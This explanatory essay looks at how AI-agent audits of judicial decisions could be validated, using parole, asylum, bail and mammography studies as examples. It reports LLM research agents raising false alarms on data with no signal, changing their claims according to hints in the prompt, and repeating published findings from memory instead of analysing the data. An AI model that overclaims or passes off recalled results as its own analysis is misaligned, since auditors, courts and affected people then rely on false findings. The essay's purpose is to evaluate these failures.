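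The two disputes would also be a poor test of how agents would handle an unfamiliar court, because the critics' objections are widely available and were probably in the models' training data. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents repeated the published findings about referees instead of analysing the data. On an older set of tasks, the agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested scored 100 percent when the files named the papers and their authors. Without the names, Claude Code scored 88.9 percent and Codex 76.5 percent. If an agent pointed out the problem of prisoners without lawyers, it might therefore be repeating the published criticism rather than finding the problem in the records.

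## What validation an AI audit would need

Most of the earlier disputes turned on facts missing from the researchers' data files. The table compares six claimed influences.

| Claimed influence | How cases reached the decision maker | Main rival explanation | Most informative check | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since a break (Israeli parole) | Prison service set the order, officially at random | Prisoners without lawyers went last | New records from the same boards | Smaller fall, cause still disputed |
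| Outdoor heat (US asylum) | Hearing dates set long in advance, but the study used completion dates | Coding errors and selective reporting | Government records for 1990–2019 | Not supported |
| Shared religion or sex (Indian courts) | By police station and charge, with rotating judges | Labelling errors that hide favouritism | Very large sample with tested labels | Average near zero, though judges may differ |
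| Defendant's face (North Carolina bail) | Nobody can assign faces at random | Poverty, illness or unpaid bail | Experiment that changed only the face | Predicts detention, effect on judges unproven |
| Race (New York bail) | Judges assigned more or less at random | Different hidden risk in each group | Risk estimates based on lenient judges | Disparity well supported, cause open |
| Individual judge (French immigration rulings) | Said to be random, never verified | Some judges received weaker cases | None, and French law now bans the comparison | Unresolved |

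No single check would have worked for all six. More data undermined the asylum finding and made the Indian result convincing, but more French rulings would not show whether some judges had received weaker cases. An audit therefore needs several checks, chosen according to what else could have produced the pattern. An AI agent that searches for influences must also account for how many it tests.

### A thousand candidate influences

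Suppose an agent tests 1,000 candidate influences on a court's decisions, and 20 of them are real. It has an 80 percent chance of detecting each real one (its statistical power) and reports everything with a p-value below 0.05. It will report about 16 of the real influences and about 49 of the 980 others. Those 49 are false findings, because about 5 percent of influences that aren't real will fall below the threshold by chance, and they make up about three-quarters of the roughly 65 findings.

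If the auditor tests those 65 on a second, independent sample of the same size, drawn from additional records, about 13 real influences and 2 false ones remain. If the auditor instead splits the original file in two, a test on each half has only about a 51 percent chance of detecting a real influence, and about 5 real findings and 2 false ones pass both tests.

A second sample removes flukes because they rarely recur, but it doesn't remove correlations caused by the order in which cases are heard. A clerk who lists weak cases last this year will probably do the same next year. That habit can make the court's decisions correlate with the hour, the daylight, the temperature and the time since the judge last ate. Suppose such habits create 30 artifacts among the 980 candidates that have no real influence, and the agent detects them as easily as it detects real influences.

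| | Real influences | Artifacts | Flukes | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artifacts, first sample | 16 | 0 | 49 | 25 percent |
| No artifacts, both samples | 13 | 0 | 2 | 84 percent |
| 30 artifacts, first sample | 16 | 24 | 48 | 18 percent |
| 30 artifacts, both samples | 13 | 19 | 2 | 37 percent |

More samples from the same court would barely help. Even with unlimited data, the agent would report all 30 artifacts along with all 20 real influences, so 60 percent of its findings would be wrong, and each wrong finding would have a tiny p-value. The artifacts could also have reassuring m-values, because other analysts of the same records would find the same patterns.

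### Asking staff and tracing records

The easiest way to guard against these artifacts is to ask the people who schedule the cases. Shroff and Vamvourellis learned from court staff how arrest times affected hearing times, so they knew that a hidden factor could mislead them only if it varied with the time of arrest.

Staff can be wrong about their own court, as the Israeli officials may have been when they called the order of cases random. An auditor should therefore compare what staff say with the timestamps. In Shroff and Vamvourellis's data, 0.1 percent of hearings took place during the scheduled lunch break but about 1 percent during the dinner break. Judges apparently sometimes worked through dinner, so the researchers advise more caution about the dinner results.

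The next check is to compare the data for a random sample of cases with the original court files. If an error affects a share *e* of the records, the chance that a sample of *n* files includes at least one example is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. In the asylum data, 27 percent of the claims had been withdrawn or abandoned, so a sample of ten files would have had a 96 percent chance of including one. Completion and hearing dates differed in about half of the cases that judges decided on their merits, so a sample of five of those files would have had a 97 percent chance of revealing the problem. Rarer errors require larger samples, and an auditor needs about 300 files for a 95 percent chance of catching an error that affects one record in a hundred.

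Tracing requires a way to find the original file. Roodman notes that the asylum data had no case identifiers, so even matching them to the government's larger dataset was hard. Tracing cannot recover facts that nobody wrote down, such as a defendant's manner. An AI agent could read far more files than a person, but a person should read some of them independently, because an agent that has misread a date column once may misread it again.

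### Limits on the search

Fixing the analysis in advance stops an analyst from choosing a method because of its result. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a test of this with eleven language models. Each analysed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed any effect, so every significant result was a false alarm. The models raised false alarms in 9.6 to 12.5 percent of experiments when they could try ten rounds of methods on the complete data, and in 5.4 to 7.9 percent when they had to settle each round's method before seeing that round's data.

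The second rule's protection came from the order of events, since the models were just as inventive under it. When the researchers ran the same methods on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the false-alarm rate rose again to between 8.8 and 12.1 percent.

Court records usually exist before the audit begins, so a promise not to look at them is hard to verify. It is better for someone else to hold back part of the data until the auditor has filed an analysis plan, much as the researchers in North Carolina kept some cases for a final test. The plan also has to be detailed. Roodman cites research in which registering a plan reduced exaggerated results if the plan was thorough. Even a thorough plan can commit the auditor to a mistake. For example, a plan to use the "hearing dates" in the asylum file would have kept the wrong dates.

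Another safeguard, correcting for many tests, requires stronger evidence the more influences the agent has tried. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005, and the chance of even one fluke falls to about 5 percent.

However, the agent would now detect only about 2 of the 20 real influences. Restoring 80 percent power would take about three times as many cases. Less strict corrections, which limit the share of false findings rather than trying to prevent them all, usually suit a first search better. Any correction depends on counting every test, including those the agent discarded, and no correction removes artifacts.

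### Other courts and unrecorded facts

Testing a finding on data from new periods and courts is a good way to expose flukes and selective reporting, as happened in the asylum dispute. To expose an artifact, the new court has to differ from the original in whatever produced the artifact. For example, the American arraignment court was a useful comparison for the Israeli boards because its meal times, unlike theirs, were fixed.

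If an influence found in one court doesn't appear in another, it may only be local. Agreement between courts can also mislead, because, as Roodman points out, published studies will agree more than the full evidence does if journals are reluctant to publish results that contradict earlier work. Changes in procedure can also rule out a test. Roodman could not use California parole hearings from the pandemic to test the effect of heat, because they took place online and it was no longer clear whose weather mattered.

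If a rival explanation involves something nobody recorded, the auditor can calculate how strong it would have to be. This is called sensitivity analysis. In its simplest form, the false gap that a hidden factor creates is:

bias = γ × δ

Here γ is how much the factor changes the chance of a favourable decision in otherwise similar cases, and δ is how much more common the factor is in one group than in the other.

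Suppose an audit finds that afternoon applicants are released 6 percentage points less often than similar morning applicants. The data don't show whether relatives came to the hearing, and their presence might raise the chance of release by 20 points. To explain the whole gap, the share of applicants with relatives present would have to be 30 percentage points lower in the afternoon, since 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The auditor can compare this explanation with a known factor to help judge whether it is plausible. In the newer Israeli data, lawyers accounted for about 3 points of the difference between early and late prisoners, so relatives would have to account for about twice as much as lawyers did there.

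Hidden factors can also conceal a real influence. In an example from Shroff and Vamvourellis, rude defendants appear more often at 3pm than at 5pm. If judges release rude defendants 20 percentage points less often, and the share of rude defendants falls by 20 points between those hours, release rates should rise by 4 points. A judge whom tiredness had made 4 points harsher by 5pm would then have the same release rate at both hours.

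The calculation shows how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result, but not whether one exists. It also assumes that the data are correct. If applied to the original asylum file, it could have made the result look secure without revealing any of the wrong cities or dates.

### Planted influences and planted artifacts

None of these checks measures how often a particular AI agent gets the answer right. To measure that, the auditor has to give the agent files with known answers. Some files would contain an influence planted by a colleague. In others, the colleague could leave every decision unchanged but move the weak cases to the end of the day, creating an artifact that looks like an influence. A third group would contain neither. The agent's detection rate is the share of planted influences it reports, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the other files in which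 it reports an influence.

Such tests already exist in other fields. Airports routinely insert images of fake weapons among the scans that baggage screeners examine, which measures how many threats they notice. For AI agents, the closest published example comes from finance. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agents had to build a forecast and say whether it would beat the historical average.

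In the 110 samples with nothing to find, the agents reported a signal 16 to 44 percent of the time, while a conventional statistical test did so 8 percent of the time. Some agents also detected more of the real signals than the test did, but when Liu let the test raise false alarms as often as the agents, no agent had a clear advantage.

Liu then told three of the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no signal at the 5 percent level, after adjusting for everything they had tried.

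| Agent | False alarms, without and with the rule | Real signals detected, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 percent, 3 percent | 74 percent, 45 percent |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 percent, 0 percent | 59 percent, 6 percent |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41 percent, 1 percent | 71 percent, 15 percent |

Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly eliminated the false alarms but made two of the agents almost useless at finding weak signals. The size of that loss could not have been predicted from the agents' earlier false-alarm rates. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 32 percent of samples when told in the prompt that a signal was very unlikely, and in 61 percent when told that earlier research had found one. An auditor should therefore test an agent with the exact prompt that the real audit will use.

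The test files also need checking for shortcuts. Liu built some test files by reusing real financial data, and several of the agents' models made forecasts by matching repeated sequences. Test files made by copying real court cases could contain the same kind of shortcut.

Planted artifacts are rarer. One example is Glöckner's simulated judge, who never tires. He recommends that researchers run such simulations before they conclude that people are irrational. Abrams and colleagues simulated sentencing in Cook County, Illinois, without any influence of race. Compared with this benchmark, the racial gap in imprisonment varied more between real judges than chance would explain. Neither simulation tested an AI agent, but both could supply files for such a test.

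A few test files are not enough. An agent that raises no false alarms in 20 empty files could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 14 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 empty files without a false alarm. The files also test the agent only on influences and artifacts that somebody thought to plant.

Another approach scores agents against analyses that experts have already done. *Fisher-R1* (2026) does this with real scientific data and reports that current agents may make subtle errors of inference even on well-defined tasks. This approach is closer to real work, but if the experts' analysis contains a mistake, an agent that repeats it will be marked correct.

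### Experiments on case order

The most direct way to test whether position in a session affects decisions is to change the order of the cases. The best example comes from breast cancer screening in England, where two experts independently examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests.

The early study *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) used only existing records. It found that seven readers at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. As in the parole study, differences between early and late cases could have produced this pattern.

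The trial that followed could test that explanation. Its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes how software randomly assigned batches of mammograms to two groups. In the first, both experts read the batch in the same order, while in the second, one expert read it forwards and the other backwards.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for more than a million women and 360 experts. The estimated recall rate fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.24 percent by the 200th woman. It fell whether experts read a batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women are an unlikely explanation. If the women at the front of each batch had been at higher risk, the recall rate would have risen for experts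 who read backwards.

In the experiment, experts chose when to take breaks, and those who worked for longer might have had lower recall rates anyway. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for sessions of different lengths and still found the fall in recall.

The result also shows why an audit should measure the quality of decisions as well as their number. The experts recalled fewer patients late in a session but found just as many cancers, so the drop was mostly in false alarms. A falling rate of recalls, or of parole grants, doesn't by itself mean that decisions are getting worse. Selective labels make quality harder to check for parole, since outcomes after release are known only for people who were granted it.

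Courts could run a similar experiment by drawing the order of cases at random each morning. In Israel, according to Meier and colleagues, a body within the courts administration now sets the order of parole cases, so one office could in principle arrange this. If about half of requests succeed, the experiment would need roughly 350 rulings for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point gap in success rates between the first and second halves of sessions, and about 2,200 for a 6-point gap. At about ten usable rulings a day, as in the newer Israeli data, that would take around 35 court days for the larger gap and 220 for the smaller one, or somewhat longer if rulings on the same day resemble each other.

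Late vans and absent lawyers would still change the order, so the auditor should compare prisoners by the position they drew, not the one they ended up with. Otherwise the lawyers' habits could bring back the problem the draw was meant to remove.

Experiments with invented cases are cheaper to run. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes one in which half the judges sentenced a minor offender before a serious one, and the other half did the reverse. In a related experiment, 131 judges read the same manslaughter case, and some gave a sentence in years and others in months. The sentences averaged 9.7 years when given in years and 5.5 years when given in months. Every judge read the same facts, so differences between cases cannot explain the gap. But judges may take less care when no real person goes to prison, so the effect in court could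 be smaller.

### How much proof each use needs

How much proof a finding needs depends on how it will be used. If acting on a false finding does harm F and ignoring a true one does harm M, it makes sense to act when the probability that the finding is true exceeds F/(F + M). If acting on a false finding is nine times as harmful as ignoring a true one, the threshold is 90 percent. If ignoring a true finding is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 percent.

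| Use | Harm from a false finding | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Private question to a judge | Distraction, or a correction for a bias that isn't there | Known error rates and a trial of whether the questions help |
| Published statistics on a court | Lost public trust and pressure on judges | Traced records, a plan fixed in advance, new data and tests of rival explanations |
| Reopening a group of cases | Extra hearings and distress for victims | Good evidence that the influence changed outcomes in that group |
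| Discipline of an official | Damage to a career and to judicial independence | Proof about that official, with individual review and a chance to reply |

An audit used only for private feedback needs the least validation. In her August 2026 proposal, Dominguez Braswell suggests software that could record a judge's first instinct about a case and show it again at the end. If the final analysis matches it exactly, the judge could ask whether this reflects confidence or an untested bias. She warns that a badly designed prompt could strengthen the first instinct instead, and wants developers to validate the design.

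Feedback based on a false finding can also do harm. For example, a consistent judge who receives a false finding that she is harsher in the afternoon might compensate by granting more afternoon requests, and the audit would then have created an extraneous influence. A court could test for this by showing judges the feedback in a random half of cases and having experts review all the decisions without knowing which cases had feedback.

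Published statistics need stronger evidence because other people will act on them and corrections spread slowly. Chatziathanasiou gives examples of writers who were still using the "hungry judge" finding to promote software years after the first objections to it.

Reopening cases may require less certainty than it seems, because the auditor doesn't have to identify which refusals were wrong. In the invented court, the tired judge refused 60 afternoon applications, 20 of them because of fatigue. A rested judge could correct those 20 by rehearing all 60, which would take six hours at the Israeli pace of six minutes a case. To test whether fatigue was the cause, the court should also rehear the 40 morning refusals, without telling the new judge which cases were heard when. If the first judge was tired, a rested judge with the same standards would grant about 20 of the afternoon applications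 and none of the morning ones. If the clerk had instead listed weak cases last, the new judge would grant none from either group.

Discipline is different because the finding has to be true of the individual judge. Suppose a court system tests 1,000 judges, of whom 10 treat one group unfairly. A test with 80 percent power and a strict significance threshold of 1 percent would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990. More than half of the flagged judges would be innocent, even with perfect data. A flag can justify having experts review a judge's cases, along with unflagged cases for comparison, but it can't justify a penalty. Judges shouldn't be penalized for fatigue anyway, since being tired isn't improper.

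### Access to records and checks on the auditor

An audit that nobody else can check is weak evidence, but court files contain private information. Meier and colleagues had to promise the Israeli courts not to distribute the data. Glöckner could not get the original parole data for his 2016 article because the people who had given the original researchers access would not let them share it. Another team later obtained the data.

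Removing details can also limit later research. Roodman could not extend Spamann's analysis of federal sentences to later years because the public data give exact dates only for 1992 to 2003. As a reasonable compromise, an independent body could hold the full records, including case numbers and timestamps, run other researchers' code on them, and release only the results.

AI agents add another difficulty if using them means sending files to an outside company. A court could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers, but it would have to test that model too. Qwen3-32B, which Liu ran locally, reported success in 40 percent of comparable samples with no signal and 44 percent of those with the strongest signal, so its verdict was almost useless for telling whether a signal was present. Newer open models may well do better.

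Whoever reviews an AI audit should have no stake in the result. Roodman's review of the asylum dispute is a good model. He sent a draft to all three researchers, mostly applied their own methods to new data, and said where he had used his own judgment. He also promised to keep a public history of revisions. Such reviewers can still be biased. Roodman notes that a critical comment probably has a better chance of publication if it overturns the original result. The reviewer should receive the AI agent's full log, and someone other than the auditor should keep the answer key for the planted files.

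Officials may also change their behaviour once they know what an audit measures. Suppose a parole judge grants two of the last ten requests in a session, a rate of 20 percent. If the audit excludes postponed cases, the judge can postpone five of the eight refusals and raise the rate to 40 percent without releasing anyone else. This would be hard to notice because postponements are common. Meier and colleagues excluded 779 of their 2,360 cases because they were postponed. An audit should follow every case from the day it enters the list and report postponements and withdrawals alongside the decisions.

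### The cost of waiting for proof

Strict standards also do harm, because real influences continue while auditors look for better evidence. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 investigated 100 possible influences, 10 of them real, with the same error rates as in Liu's experiment. Without the 5 percent rule, it would report about 7 real influences and 31 false ones. With the rule, it would report between 4 and 5 real ones and about 3 false ones. The shorter list is much more reliable, but it omits two or three of the real influences on the longer one. GPT-6.1 Sol would usually report nothing.

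*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents for testing hypotheses, treats better detection as meaningful only once the false-alarm rate is under control. That rule is sensible for announcing a discovery but less suitable for deciding what a court should do, because the people harmed by a real bias have no reason to prefer missing a bias to raising a false alarm.

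The harm from a missed influence can be large. Meier and colleagues estimate that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by 1 percentage point lowers the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 points. If they are right, refusing parole because of a late hearing harms the prisoner and leads to more crime. Their estimate depends on cases being heard in a nearly random order, which is disputed.

But acting early can also do harm, even when the remedy looks safe. Laboratory studies suggested that people miss more the longer they search, which led to rules limiting how long staff in some kinds of cancer screening may work without a break. In the English mammography data, experts recalled more healthy women just after a break but found no more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would mean 28,400 unnecessary recalls a year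 in a programme that screens two million women. They recommend letting experts choose how long to work before a break.

The best early remedies are therefore cheap, easy to reverse and useful under several explanations. Hearing parole cases in random order meets all three conditions. Prisoners without lawyers would no longer usually go last, and the court would learn from its own records whether the time of day affected decisions, although judges would still get tired.
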